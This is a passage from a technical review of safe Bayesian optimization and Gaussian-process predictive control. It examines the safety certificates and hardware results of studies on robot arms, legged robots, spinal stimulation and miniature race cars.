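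The multiplier of 2.797 for the initial tank certificate also doesn't appear to come from the group's formula for its confidence bounds, which includes an RKHS norm bound. It equals √(2·ln(3/0.06)), a standard bound for three Gaussian errors at one moment with a total risk of 6%. The group acknowledges that its guarantees apply step by step and don't cover the risk accumulated over a whole run. The printed numbers are also inconsistent, since the certified range for the third tank starts at 0.114, below the 0.12 m lower limit in the plant's parameter list.

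The exact Gaussian process would be too slow for a real plant, because it took 66.5 seconds per prediction and the controller has to act every second. An approximation that summarises the data with 20 to 30 representative points took about 0.03 seconds. Its 95% intervals covered about 94% of the test values overall but only 83% in the second tank.

### Budgets for violations

A safety test applied separately to each trial still allows some violations over many trials. Fiducioso and colleagues require each of their three limits to hold each day with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε were 1%, a season of 180 days could have up to 5.4 violations on average, even with a perfect model. An engineer who wants at most a 5% risk of any violation during the season would have to divide that risk among all 540 checks, as Zimmer and colleagues do in their theorem, which would make the search very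 cautious.

Other methods accept some constraint violations. *Violation-aware contextual Bayesian optimization for controller performance optimization with unmodeled constraints* presents an algorithm that works within a fixed budget of violations while conditions such as the weather change. It is a compromise between constrained and safe Bayesian optimization. The budget lets the plant's operator decide how much total violation is acceptable over the whole tuning period.

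A limit can apply to a total over time instead of to each moment. Xu, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven adaptive building thermal controller tuning with constraints*, minimise a room controller's energy use while keeping each day's cumulative discomfort below a threshold. A room can therefore be slightly too cold for an hour if it is comfortable for the rest of the day. Their primal-dual method penalises exceeding the limit and increases the penalty while the excess continues. Such methods generally reduce violations over time but don't rule them out on a given day.

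Engineers have also applied Bayesian optimization to heat-pump controllers, space cooling and engine calibration. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) covers an engine that mixes diesel with a less easily ignited fuel to raise efficiency and cut emissions. A violation budget suits limits on comfort, energy use or emissions, where briefly exceeding the limit does little harm. It is poorly suited to rail pressure because a single large overshoot can damage the engine.

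## Can a robot arm search beyond its first safe settings without a collision?

SafeOpt can't reach a safe region if unsafe settings separate it from the safe settings where the search began. Two successors, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt, try controllers outside the certified region and switch to a known safe controller if the robot strays too far. In hardware tests, a balancing pendulum never fell and a robot arm never came closer to a wall than its limit allowed. The arm result comes from three runs, and the study doesn't report how close the arm came to the wall.

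*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small simulated system that has a single gain a between −6 and 5. Without noise, the state settles at (1.01 − 0.2·√|a|)² and must stay below 0.9. Gains between about −0.09 and 0.09 break that limit, and all others respect it. The best gain is −6, which holds the state at 0.27. A SafeOpt search that starts from a positive gain gets no further than 5, where the state settles at 0.32. The safety margin shrinks to nothing as the gain falls toward 0.09, so SafeOpt cannot certify a step across the unsafe gap.

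### Switching controllers in the middle of a trial

SafeOpt keeps the same gains for a whole trial. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) monitors the robot's motion and can switch controllers during a trial, which lets it test gains that no certificate covers. Its safe set contains pairs of a controller and a starting state from which that controller is safe. If an untested controller brings the robot into a state from one of these pairs, the paired controller can take over.

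A new pair (a′, x′) enters the safe set if some certified pair (a, x) satisfies

lower bound at (a, x) − Lₐ·|a − a′| − Lₓ·(|x − x′| + μ) ≥ 0,

where Lₐ and Lₓ limit how fast safety can change with the gains and with the starting state, and μ is the rounding error of the grid of states. The search has three stages.

1. Run ordinary SafeOpt from the normal starting state until the safe set stops growing and the best certified controller is clear.
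2. Start certified trials from other states, to learn where the known controllers can recover. This stage doesn't look for better gains.
3. Run an uncertified controller from a certified starting state. If the robot reaches the edge of the region in which a known controller is certified, switch to that controller. If the trial ends without a switch, add the new controller to the safe set and return to the first stage around it.

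Without the second stage, the region with a known way back would be very small, and GoSafe would have to interrupt many harmless trials. An interruption doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe, so GoSafe keeps a list of interrupted trials and may repeat one after the region has grown.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at its end. They tuned two of the controller's four gains, each between 0 and 1, with an assumed length scale of only 0.01. The arm and pole each had to stay within 90 degrees of their targets. The algorithm received measurements 50 times a second, far below the 1,000 or so typical in robotics.

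The first stage took 20 trials and the second took 100. In the third stage, the backup controller cut most trials short. Eventually the search found a second safe region, whose best controller scored slightly higher than the best one SafeOpt could reach. The pole did not fall in any run, but this improvement took well over a hundred extra trials.

For comparison, the group ran a constrained Bayesian optimizer. It found a similarly good controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Its assumed length scale was ten times as long as GoSafe's, which may explain both the faster search and some of the failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate.

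The pendulum had a wide safety margin. The safety value was the distance to the nearer angle limit, at most 1.57 radians, and the algorithm switched controllers when the certified value fell below 1. If the values are in radians, as the definition implies, it switched while the pessimistic prediction still left about 57 degrees to the limit. The group also recorded a safety value of 0 for every interrupted trial, as if the pole had reached the limit. This made the model more cautious around those gains, even though the pole had stayed up.

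### What a rescue requires

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt keep SafeOpt's requirements, including the safe seed and the RKHS norm bound, and add several of their own.

- **A fully measured state.** What happens next may depend only on the current state and the controller. If an arm holds an object that can slip, and no sensor detects the slip, two situations that look the same can end differently.
- **A limit that applies at each moment.** Distance to a wall qualifies. A limit on the total heat in a motor does not, because a trial might use 80% of the allowance before the switch and the backup might need another 30%.
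- **A bound on movement between measurements.** The robot must not be able to jump past the edge of the recoverable region before the computer sees it.
- **A Lipschitz constant for the state**, in addition to the one for the gains.

To guarantee that the search finds the best controller, Baumann and colleagues also assume that a backup is available along that controller's whole path. GoSafe will always interrupt a controller that takes the robot through unfamiliar states on its way to the target, even if the controller is very good.

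Neither algorithm needs a model of the robot's motion, unlike safety filters that check every action. GoSafe needs trials from many starting states, which it stores on a grid. An arm's hand has three position values and three velocity values, so a grid with only ten points for each has a million states, before any gains are added. Sukhija and colleagues describe GoSafe as impractical beyond about three state dimensions.

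### From a pendulum to an arm

GoSafeOpt drops the second stage. If a controller has completed a safe trial, it is also safe from every state it passed through, because the rest of the path would be the same however the robot reached that state. Each safe trial therefore provides recovery points without further experiments, whatever the dimension of the state. Sukhija and colleagues typically keep 50 to 100 points from each trial.

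The algorithm alternates between certified SafeOpt trials and trials of the most uncertain gains outside the safe set. During an uncertified trial, it compares each measured state x with the stored points. The trial may continue as long as some stored point xₛ, recorded with gains aₛ, satisfies

lower bound for aₛ ≥ Lₓ·(|x − xₛ| + Ξ),

where Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement. Otherwise the stored gains with the largest remaining margin take over.

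Suppose a stored controller has a certified clearance of 10 cm, Lₓ is 1, and the hand can move 0.5 cm between checks. An untested controller may then take the hand up to 9.5 cm from the stored point. By the next check the hand may be 10 cm away, where the stored controller's certified clearance is zero. The theorem rules out crossing the limit, but the robot may come arbitrarily close to it. If the true Lₓ is 2, the permitted distance should have been 4.5 cm, and switching to the stored controller from 9.5 cm away could carry the hand 9 cm past the limit.

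Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm. Its controller makes the hand behave as if springs and dampers pulled it along the desired path. The group tuned the stiffness in three directions, from 0 to 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, starting at 0.6 times that value in each direction. The arm had to follow the path closely without touching a wall beside it. The computer measured the state 250 times a second and checked the recovery condition 100 times a second.

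The group ran GoSafeOpt and the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt from the four-gain quadrotor experiments three times each, with 50 trials per run. Neither algorithm broke the distance limit. GoSafeOpt scored considerably better, and its best controller, which had a stiffness of 1.2 in two directions, was more aggressive than the manufacturer's and tracked the path better.

These values are at the top of the permitted range, so stiffer gains might have scored higher. The engineers set this range by hand, and it also acted as a safeguard. The assumed length scale was 0.1, so a value of 1.2 is six length scales from the seed, which is far for SafeOpt to travel in small certified steps within 50 trials. Sukhija and colleagues say they cannot prove that the arm had separate safe regions in this task, so GoSafeOpt's advantage may come from a shortcut through a single connected region.

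The paper's pictures show one case in which an untested controller moves the hand towards the wall, the backup takes over, and the hand moves away. The paper doesn't say how often this happened in the three runs, or how close the hand came to the wall. The distance limit was based on a rectangle drawn larger than the wall, so a violation might not have meant contact, but the paper doesn't give the width of the gap.

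Observing no violations in 150 trials is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 2% per trial. The theorem applies to whole runs, however, and three clean runs would not be surprising even if more than half of all runs contained a violation. Because the SafeOpt comparison also had no violations, the test is evidence that GoSafeOpt explored further with no observed loss of safety, but not that it was safer.

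The settings also departed from the theorem. To save computation, the group replaced the recovery condition with fixed distance tolerances around the stored points. Points with a comfortable safety margin should get the larger tolerance, but the table lists about 0.35 length scales for them and 0.46 for points with a thin margin. The two values may be swapped. The group chose the range for these settings in a simulator, then adjusted them in controlled experiments on the arm that no certificate covered. The group fixed the confidence multiplier at 3.

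### Where the simulated failures happened

The group also ran GoSafeOpt on a simulated Panda, where the whole safe set could be measured by trying every combination of settings on a grid. In a task with two tuned quantities, the safe set had two separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region that contained its starting controller and barely improved on that controller. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid.

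GoSafeOpt's trials were 99.9% safe on average over 20 runs of 200 trials, or about four failures in 4,000. All the failures occurred in the certified SafeOpt stage, even though the multiplier was 4. In this stage the algorithm relies on the certificate and doesn't check whether it should switch, so it has no backup if the certificate is wrong. An obvious addition would be to run the recovery check during certified trials too, though this would cause more interruptions.

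In a harder simulated task with four tuned quantities, neither GoSafeOpt nor the swarm version of SafeOpt had a failure in 20 runs. A constrained optimizer matched GoSafeOpt's score but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

The one-gain example from the start of this section shows that both certified and uncertified trials are necessary. GoSafeOpt found the better region sooner with five certified trials per round than with ten. With only one certified trial per round and ten uncertified trials, it got stuck because it had stored too few points to let an untested controller finish.

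### A cheaper way to draw the safe region

A Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, because in a simple implementation the computation for each update grows with the cube of the number of trials. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a weighted average in an algorithm called CoLSafe. CoLSafe predicts the safety value of a setting by averaging the measurements within a fixed distance λ, called the bandwidth, with more weight on closer measurements. This requires no matrix inversion, so the computation grows at most in proportion to the number of trials.

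The certificate comes from a bound on the error of this average. For a single safety value, once the measurements nearby have a total weight κ above 1, the bound is

L·λ + (2s/√κ) · √(ln(D·√(1 + κ)/δ)),

where L is the Lipschitz constant, s the noise level, D the number of candidate settings and δ the allowed failure probability. The first term covers the change in the true function within the bandwidth, and the second covers noise. A new setting is safe if a tried setting's average, minus this bound, minus L times the distance between the two, still clears the threshold. CoLSafe thus relies on a slope limit as LoSBO does, but it allows random noise without a fixed maximum.

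With 1,000 candidates and δ at 1%, nine readings at the same setting reduce the noise term to about 2.4 times the noise level. More readings reduce it further, but they don't change the first term, which is L times the bandwidth. Baumann and colleagues used an L of 1.75 and a bandwidth of 0.5, so their bound is never below 0.875. The robot therefore cannot certify any neighbour from a setting whose safety value is less than 0.875 above the threshold, however often it repeats that setting.

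Their simulations are consistent with this. On the simulated Panda, CoLSafe's safe set was large after one trial and stopped growing after about 60. SafeOpt's set grew more slowly but eventually included settings that CoLSafe never reached. By the last of 410 trials, SafeOpt needed around an hour on a laptop to choose the next setting, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. Few physical experiments run that long, so the time saved matters most for small on-board computers or long campaigns.

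On the real Panda, the group tuned the same three stiffness values as in the GoSafeOpt study, with the same score and wall limit. Tuning started from the manufacturer's controller, and after every five trials the group ran an extra one with the gains that looked best so far. CoLSafe had no failures and improved faster than SafeOpt. The manufacturer's controller is a much better starting point than the 0.6 used earlier, and the search range extended only a fifth above it.

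The paper again reports only scores, not clearance. The certificate requires L to be at least as large as the true slope, and the group assumes L is known, leaving its estimation from data to future work. Like SafeOpt, CoLSafe doesn't jump to separate regions.

### Noise with outliers

The usual proofs assume that large measurement errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The noise bounds of Tokmak and colleagues, discussed in connection with industrial drives, do not require this assumption.

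Their method, known as the scenario approach, needs a noise model from which a computer can draw samples. Before each round it draws a number of simulated errors and takes the largest as the bound on the real one. The number of draws m follows from

(1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²)

for a single measured quantity, where t is the round, ν the accepted chance that an error exceeds its bound, and κ the accepted chance that the draws were misleading. With the group's values of 10% for ν and 0.1% for κ, this takes 71 draws in the first round and 171 in round 200. The multiplier then equals the RKHS norm bound plus a term that grows with the accumulated error bounds.

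The theorem states that all rounds are safe with 90% probability, but the proof appears to limit the risk to 10% in each round separately, which would allow a much higher total risk over 200 rounds. The real risk per round is probably much lower than 10%, because the multiplier depends on the sum of all squared errors, and most errors are far smaller than the largest of 71 draws.

The test with outliers used an artificial function of one variable. The new method remained safe and the standard one violated the limit. However, the standard method assumed a noise level of 0.00001, while the true noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22 at an input of 1. The test is evidence that badly understating the noise level invalidates a certificate, but it doesn't show that the standard method would fail with a realistic noise level.

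Tokmak and colleagues used ordinary Gaussian noise for the simulated Panda, so the robot experiment didn't test the method's main feature. The algorithm tuned two quantities over 200 trials without violating the safety limit, which required the hand to make enough progress towards its target. The simulation had no obstacle to hit. The group also set the norm bound to 1 without deriving it for the robot, although the certificate depends on this bound as much as on the noise.

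### Starting from a library of simulated behaviours

Simulation can also help a robot search beyond its first safe settings. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first builds a large library of behaviours in simulation. For a robot that hits a hockey puck, the library has one behaviour for each place where the puck might come to rest. To choose it, the method simulates every candidate under many conditions, such as different friction or mass, and keeps the one with the best worst-case safety score.

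The real robot then searches the library, which has only two dimensions for the puck task regardless of how many parameters each behaviour has. One Gaussian process predicts safety and another predicts reward, and both use the simulated scores as their starting predictions. The algorithm picks the behaviour with the largest expected improvement among those that pass SafeOpt's pessimistic safety test.

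The simulator predicts a safety score for every behaviour, so the robot can try one far from any it has already tested. If a distant behaviour has a predicted score of 0.8, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2, its pessimistic score is 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the behaviour may run. SafeOpt would need a series of real trials to reach the same behaviour. However, the safety of the first trials depends on the simulator's accuracy, and Kaushik and colleagues claim to minimise violations, not to rule them out.

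In experiments on a real robot, SafeAPT found good behaviours in less than a minute of interaction and broke the safety limit less often than the three methods it was compared with. If the real friction lies outside the simulated range, the outcome could be worse than the recorded worst case. The algorithm also has no backup controller during a shot.

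## What has safe tuning achieved on legged robots?

GoSafeOpt, which kept a robot arm away from a wall, has also tuned a four-legged robot. None of its roughly 300 hardware trials broke the safety limit, which covered how closely the joints followed their planned angles, not whether the robot fell. A search on a two-legged robot had weaker protection and only corrected gains that already worked in simulation. Researchers had tuned legged robots without any safety certificate long before this. Stenger and colleagues date the first Bayesian optimization on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and others tuned a robot's gait.

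### Why a fall is hard to predict

A drone with slightly worse gains usually flies slightly worse, but a legged robot may walk almost as well as before until the gains reach a point where a foot slips or lands late and the robot falls. One reason is that the forces on the robot change abruptly when a foot lands, and a small change in gains can alter the order in which the feet land. Another is that a tilting body either recovers or keeps tipping, so two nearly identical trials might end with largest tilts of 20 and 90 degrees. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) describes the cost function for such robots as discontinuous.

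The certificate assumes that no such jump exists. Suppose the safety value is 1.5 on one side of the edge and −1.5 on the other. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel and a prior standard deviation of 1, any function with this drop has an RKHS norm of at least

√(4.5 / (1 − k(d))),

where d is the width of the drop in length scales. The result is 3.0 for a drop over one length scale, 18 for a tenth of a length scale and about 170 for a hundredth. A true jump has no finite norm at all, so no valid norm bound exists. The multiplier has to be at least as large as the bound, and with a multiplier of 18 the seed in the worked example would fail its own test after a reading of 1.5.

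With the multipliers engineers use in practice, the model does not predict the drop, as in the inverter simulation. If the robot in the worked example falls at every setting beyond 0.7 length scales, the two readings of 1.5 do not reveal this, and the robot falls in the next trial, at the border of 0.92.

Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting a quantity that worsens before the robot falls, such as the trunk's tilt or the joints' tracking error, so that the search stops at the limit, before a fall. This works only if the quantity worsens gradually enough for the model to predict.

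They can also change how the model compares controllers. *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion* (Antonova, Rai and Atkeson, 2016) measured the distance between two controllers by basic features of the gait, so a controller that walks and one that falls can count as very different even if their parameters are close. In simulation, this quickly ruled out most unstable controllers, and the search tuned a 16-parameter walking model in fewer than 100 trials.

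A third option is to make falls harmless. Zhai, Li and Rosendo (2021), in *Scaffolded Learning of In-place Trotting Gait for a Quadruped Robot*, held their robot up with physical supports while it learned to trot on the spot. Gradually reducing the support led to a more stable gait than keeping the supports at a fixed height.

### Six gains on a quadruped

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, took the first of these routes on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Its controller plans the motion of the body and feet with a simplified model and converts the plan into joint torques. Because real motors have friction and delays that the model leaves out, the controller adds a correction to each planned torque:

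torque = planned torque + k_p · (angle error) + k_d · (speed error).

The group tuned three pairs of k_p and k_d, presumably one pair each for the hip, thigh and calf joints. The safety limit applied to the largest joint-angle error in each trial.

Simulation had a smaller role here than in many earlier studies. The starting gains on the robot were roughly hand-tuned. The length scales for the gains were 0.3 on the robot, against 0.1 and 0.05 in simulation, so the group did not just copy its simulated settings. If it scaled the gains the same way in both places, the hardware model assumed a response three to six times gentler, which is less cautious. The simulator was a test bench, with motors that delivered 10% to 27% less torque than commanded and an artificial disturbance at each joint.

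Widmer and colleagues give a β of 16 for the safety limits, which is probably the square of the multiplier, since β enters their theorem unsquared. A multiplier of 4 would reduce the certified radius in the worked example from 0.47 to 0.22 length scales.

The search alternated between ten certified trials and five uncertified ones, in which a known safe controller could take over. It tuned the trot for 50 trials and then the crawl for another 50, and the group ran the experiment three times. There were no violations in about 300 trials, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 1% per trial.

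An ordinary optimizer without safety limits was tested only in simulation, where it broke the limit in 4.7% of trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl. The safe methods never broke it. At those rates, the ordinary optimizer would have caused about 19 violations in 300 trials. The lack of violations on hardware is therefore evidence that the certificate helped, provided the robot behaved somewhat like the simulator. GoSafeOpt found nearly as good a controller as the ordinary optimizer in simulation, and it found good gains faster than SafeOpt.

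Widmer and colleagues plot the robot's joint error, which fell clearly for both gaits after tuning, but they give no percentage for the improvement. They also pushed the robot and put socks on its feet to make it slip. It crashed easily with the starting gains but recovered with the tuned ones.

### What one gait can teach about another

The gains that worked best for the trot worked badly for the crawl, so the group gave the gait to the model as a context variable. Five numbers describe the gait: the duration of one cycle, the share of the cycle that a foot spends on the ground, and three timing offsets between the legs. The user chose the gait and the algorithm did not change it, although *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, lists it among the tuned quantities.

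The table shows how similar each gait is to the trot under the model, assuming the printed numbers enter a single Matérn-3/2 kernel with the hardware length scale of 0.5.

| Gait | Cycle (s) | Share on ground | Timing offsets | Similarity to trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Flying trot | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.91 |
| Pronk (all four legs together) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.23 |
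| Crawl | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.11 |

The similarity between the trot and the crawl was 0.11, so the trot data could hardly affect predictions for the crawl and were not enough to certify any crawl gains as safe. The crawl therefore needed its own safe seed.

Widmer and colleagues say that the contextual search learned the crawl faster because it reused the trot data. This is hard to reconcile with their settings. In simulation, the context length scales were only 0.1, and the same calculation gives a similarity between the gaits of about one ten-millionth. The contextual version may instead have done better because it ignored the trot data, which a version without context could mistake for evidence about the crawl. If the group rescaled the gait numbers or combined the kernels differently, more information could carry over.

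The group also used the model to predict gains for the flying trot and the pronk, which had not been tried, and found them reasonably good. For the flying trot, this is plausible given the similarity of 0.91, though the worked example requires 0.94 for certification at a multiplier of 4. The gains for both gaits were predictions to try out, without a certificate.

### A biped with a simulated safe region

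Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) tuned a walking controller for Cassie, a person-sized two-legged robot, in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics*. The controller selected from a library of 1,331 gaits designed with hybrid zero dynamics, a method that computes repeating walking motions from a full model of the robot, including the impact of each step. The gaits were indexed by forward speed, sideways speed and walking height, and feedback gains corrected the selected gait as the robot walked.

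This structure alone does not make every choice of gains safe. Yang and colleagues started their search in simulation because random gains could have destabilised the real robot. The search needed 100 trials for each of four stepping-in-place gaits and then 25 for each remaining gait, about 8,000 in total. The learned gains let the simulated robot follow 1,656 commands without falling, compared with 724 for the earlier hand-tuned gains. They also reduced the average errors in forward speed, sideways speed and height by 46%, 41% and 58%.

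The group then built a safe region for the hardware trials:

1. Simulate the tuned controller with many commands and record the speed and height at which the robot settles whenever it stays up.
2. Choose some of these points by hand as the corners of a solid shape that lies within the stable region.
3. On the real robot, choose only gains for which the model gives a high enough probability that the robot will settle inside the shape.

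The method is constrained Bayesian optimization with a strict probability requirement. Yang and colleagues describe the hardware stage as having a safety guarantee, but the method lacks SafeOpt's theorem. The shape that limits how the robot walks comes from tests with the simulated gains, and a speed and height that are stable with those gains may be unstable with others. The constraint uses the average motion over the last five seconds, so it has no natural value for a robot that has already fallen.

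The hardware search adjusted four corrections to the gains and two speed offsets. It used ten trials at each of three heights between 0.8 and 1 m, with the robot stepping in place. Each trial took less than a minute. In before-and-after plots, the robot walked more smoothly and followed commands more closely with the tuned controller than with the one taken straight from simulation.

Yang and colleagues report no "extreme unstable gaits" on the robot. This is weaker evidence than a count of violations, and 30 trials without a fall would still be consistent with a fall rate of up to about 10%. Much of the safety came from the 8,000 simulated trials, which gave the robot a working controller before the hardware trials began.

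### Muscles and stimulated legs

Controlling a muscle-driven body can require tuning far more than six gains. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) targets problems with hundreds or thousands of parameters. Its algorithm, HdSafeBO, compresses the settings into fewer dimensions while trying to preserve the distances between them, then searches a box around the best safe setting. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures, where an unsafe trial counts as a failure.

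It also replaces the pessimistic safety test with an optimistic one. A setting may run if

μ + βσ ≥ 0, with Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α,

where α is the required probability that the trial is safe and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an α of 95%, β has to be −1.64 or lower, which gives back a pessimistic test. A positive β is allowed only if α is below 50%. The optimistic version therefore promises less than even odds that a given trial is safe, a very different certificate from SafeOpt's.

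On artificial functions with 1,000 inputs, whose output varied along only 40 directions, 81% of HdSafeBO's samples were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for the other methods. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points.

The largest simulated body was an arm and hand with 55 muscles. Its task was to turn a bottle upright and hold it, with a safety limit on the bottle's landing speed. Combining the muscles into five groups that work together reduced the controller's parameters from 3,575 to 325. HdSafeBO learned the task faster and with fewer unsafe trials than the methods it was compared with.

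The leg experiments involved a paralysed patient with electrodes implanted along the spinal cord. The algorithm chose which of 16 contacts to use and how much current to apply, aiming to activate one leg muscle with as little effect on the others as possible. Wei and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simulated nervous system with two leg muscles, limiting the strongest muscle activation.

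Wei and colleagues started with 132 configurations for the patient, based on clinical knowledge, and ran 504 more trials over a month. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. Three configurations (0.6% of the trials) were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though without pain or physical damage. This is a far lower rate than the optimistic test guarantees. Wei and colleagues note that clinical knowledge had already restricted the search range, and that their method may cause more unsafe trials on an unexplored problem.

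### How close did the robots come to falling?

The quadruped and biped searches seem to have stayed well away from a fall. On the Go1, the objective and the safety limit both measured joint error, so searching for better tracking generally moved away from the limit. Even without a certificate, more than 90% of simulated trials stayed within the limit, so most of the search range was harmless.

The more likely danger was that gains set too high would make the motors vibrate. Widmer and colleagues addressed this by adding a penalty on joint speed to the objective. The safety limit did not cover vibration, so the certificate did not directly protect against it.

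With the starting gains, the robot crashed easily when pushed or on a slippery surface. But the group added these disturbances after tuning, and the certificate covered only the conditions of the tuning trials. Cassie's hardware search was milder still, because the robot stepped in place and started from gains that had kept it upright in simulation.

The backup controller on the Go1 would probably be least reliable near a fall. GoSafeOpt assumes full state measurements, but the 24 values that Widmer and colleagues describe are joint angles and speeds, which leave out the height, tilt and speed of the trunk. A robot can have the same joint angles when it is upright and when it is tipping over, so a stored controller that is safe for an upright robot may not help one that is tipping over.

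The group also used a looser switching rule on the robot than in simulation. An uncertified trial could continue up to 3.3 units from a stored state with a thin safety margin, compared with 1.0 in simulation. Widmer and colleagues warn that a poor choice of these settings can make the uncertified trials unsafe.

The objection that falls are too abrupt to certify therefore remains open, despite the absence of violations. Researchers could test it directly by hanging the robot in a harness after the search and raising or lowering the gains until it falls, to see whether the certified set ends before the gains that cause a fall. Sukhija and colleagues made a similar comparison for their simulated arm, but neither hardware study includes one for a walking robot.

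## What did Gaussian-process predictive control achieve on race cars and mobile robots?

The legged-robot searches set a few gains before each trial and evaluated them afterwards. A race car can leave the track in a fraction of a second, so its controller has to account for the risk of every command. Gaussian-process predictive control plans with a learned model and keeps a larger margin from the track edge where that model is uncertain. Developers of such controllers report that they improved the driving of a miniature and a full-size race car and drove a 900 kg robot more than 5 km off road.

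None of these runs was certified safe. The controllers kept cautious margins, but the shortcuts that let them run in real time invalidate the proof behind those margins. One hardware study on a miniature racer has a safety theorem, but it bounds the lap time, not the distance to the track's edge, and one lap in about 65 violated that bound.

### A simple model plus a learned correction

Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model, carries out the first step and plans again. The model has to be quick to compute and also right about the tyres, whose forces are hard to describe near the limit of grip. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore keep a simple physical model, the nominal model, and let a Gaussian process learn its error:

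next state = f(state, command) + g(state, command) + noise.

Here f is the nominal model and g is its unknown error. At each time step, the difference between the state the car reached and the state f predicted is a noisy measurement of g.

Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, describe a car by its two position coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Position and heading follow from the last three by geometry, so the Gaussian process corrects the nominal model only for those three, which leaves much less to learn. The controller collects its first data by driving with the nominal model alone, without a learned safety margin.

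### How uncertainty narrows the track

A plan is a sequence of predicted positions, and each prediction has an uncertainty that carries over into the next one. In one dimension, the rule is

new variance = a² · (old variance) + s²,

where a is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks during one step, and s² is the uncertainty that the step adds through the learned model and the noise. The controllers use the same rule with matrices.

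Suppose the car must stay within a distance r of the centreline. Because its future position is uncertain, the controller holds the predicted position to a tighter limit:

distance from centreline ≤ r − m·σ, with m = √(−2·ln(1 − p)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the position in its most uncertain direction, and p is the required probability that the car is on the track at that step. A circle of radius m·σ around the predicted position contains the true position with probability at least p, so if the whole circle fits on the track, the car is on the track with at least that probability. When p is 95%, m is 2.45.

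For example, on a miniature track with r = 23 cm, a controller might look 15 steps ahead, with each step adding s = 0.5 cm.

| What one step does to an existing error | σ after 15 steps | Allowed distance with m = 1 | Allowed distance for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 20% | 0.8 cm | 22.2 cm | 21.0 cm |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1.9 cm | 21.1 cm | 18.3 cm |
| Enlarges it by 5% | 2.8 cm | 20.2 cm | 16.0 cm |

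Learning and feedback both give the car more room. If new data halve s, the limit in the last row moves from 16.0 to 19.5 cm, so the car can take a wider and faster line through a bend. The general method of Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger assumes that a simple feedback law will correct deviations as they arise, as in the first row. Without that assumption, the predicted uncertainty can grow so quickly that the controller becomes unnecessarily conservative.

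A path-following robot uses the same idea, with the edges of a corridor around the path in place of the track's borders. For a single straight border, only errors towards the border matter, so 95% needs a multiplier of 1.64. With two borders, the controller can split the risk between them, which raises the multiplier to 1.96. The 2017 text's formula for several borders divides the required probability by the number of borders, when it should divide the accepted risk. For two borders and 95%, the printed formula gives a multiplier of −0.06, which would move the limits slightly outwards.

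### The shortcuts that break the proof

The tightened limit is valid if the predicted uncertainty is right. In practice it is an estimate, for several reasons.

A Gaussian distribution that passes through a nonlinear model doesn't stay Gaussian. Hewing and colleagues therefore approximate the true distribution with a Gaussian at every step, linearizing the model at the predicted state. Strict bounds on the true distribution exist for some systems, but the group describes them as very conservative and demanding to compute, and accepts practical approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees". The crudest approximation ignores the correlation between errors in the state and errors in the learned correction. Depending on the sign of that correlation, the controller becomes either too cautious or overconfident.

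In the simulated races, planning with all 350 data points took 105 ms on average, but the car needed a new command every 30 ms. A faster version took 12 ms, plus 2.5 ms to update its summary of the data, which consists of 10 points placed along the previous plan. It also computes the uncertainty along the previous plan instead of the current one. Both approximations work well as long as consecutive plans are similar. They should be least accurate when the car has to change its plan suddenly, for instance after a slide, which is also when the margin matters most.

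The miniature-car controller treats the tightened limits as soft, so a plan may cross them but is penalized for doing so. Otherwise, a disturbance could leave the controller with no plan that respects the limits, and so no command to send. To avoid excessive caution, the controller applies the margin only to the first 15 of its 30 planned steps and holds the later steps to the full track width.

The miniature-car controller also doesn't require its plans to end safely. Each plan covers 0.9 seconds, so a car could satisfy every limit in that time and still arrive at the last step too fast for the next bend. Control theorists usually prevent this by requiring each plan to end in a final safe set, a group of states in which a known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely.

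Finally, Hewing and colleagues used a thin margin in their simulations. They set m to 1, which by the formula above guarantees only a 39% chance of being on the track at a given step. The circle argument is pessimistic, and at a nearly straight edge the chance is closer to 84%, but either figure is far too low to certify safety over a race. An 8.9-second lap contains about 300 commands, so keeping the sum of the single-step risks below 5% would take a multiplier of about 4.2.

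### From simulated laps to a real car

In simulation, the group created a "true" car by randomly changing all the parameters of the nominal model by up to 15%. They recorded one lap of this car driven with the nominal controller and trained the Gaussian process on it. They then simulated 200 noisy laps for each controller.

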